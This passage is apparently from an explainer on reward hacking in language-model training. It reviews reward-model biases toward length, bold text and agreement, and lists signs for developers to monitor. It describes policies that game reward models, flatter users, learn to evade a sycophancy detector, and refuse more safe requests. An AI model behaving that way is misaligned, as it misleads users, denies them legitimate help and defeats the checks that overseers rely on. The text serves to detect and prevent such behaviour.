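Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. The same correction can have any of these effects, depending on the policy's starting point. Developers therefore have to examine what the trained policy writes. None of the 30 published studies of bias corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked.

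ArmoRM scores answers on many criteria, with mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting tests, it was close to neutral on lists and emojis, but it chose answers with bold text 98% of the time and answers with links only 27% of the time. Its correction for verbosity does not address bold text.

Scoring criteria separately makes a reward model harder to exploit if a good score on one criterion can't make up for a bad score on another, and if the scorers' errors are independent. Suppose each of three scorers wrongly approves a flattering answer 20% of the time, and the answer needs all three approvals. All three will wrongly approve it 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time if they share a bias. With a weighted sum, one scorer's large error may be enough to give the answer a high reward.

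A policy can also exploit a new criterion. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing, but the penalty requires a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a false belief. A policy trained against that detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Splitting the reward into separate criteria makes some exploitation easier to see, but without independent checks the policy often just exploits whatever the criteria miss.

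### Warning signs to monitor

Developers should run these checks on the policy's own answers throughout training and compare the results with those of the starting model.

- The reward keeps rising, but people comparing answers blind no longer prefer the newer version.
- The reward model's scores and those of a second model, trained on labels from different judges, move apart.
- Answers get longer, and the policy's advantage disappears when people compare answers of similar length.
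- More answers contain bold text, headings, lists or emojis, and their scores drop when the formatting is removed.
- The policy corrects a false claim when asked a neutral question but accepts it when the user seems to believe it.
- Stated confidence rises while accuracy on open-ended questions with known answers stays flat or falls.
- The policy refuses more safe requests, or sends more users to a professional when they need a direct answer.
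- Several answers to the same prompt get nearly the same score although people see clear differences between them.
- Experienced testers say that the assistant feels wrong, even though the benchmarks and user ratings look good.
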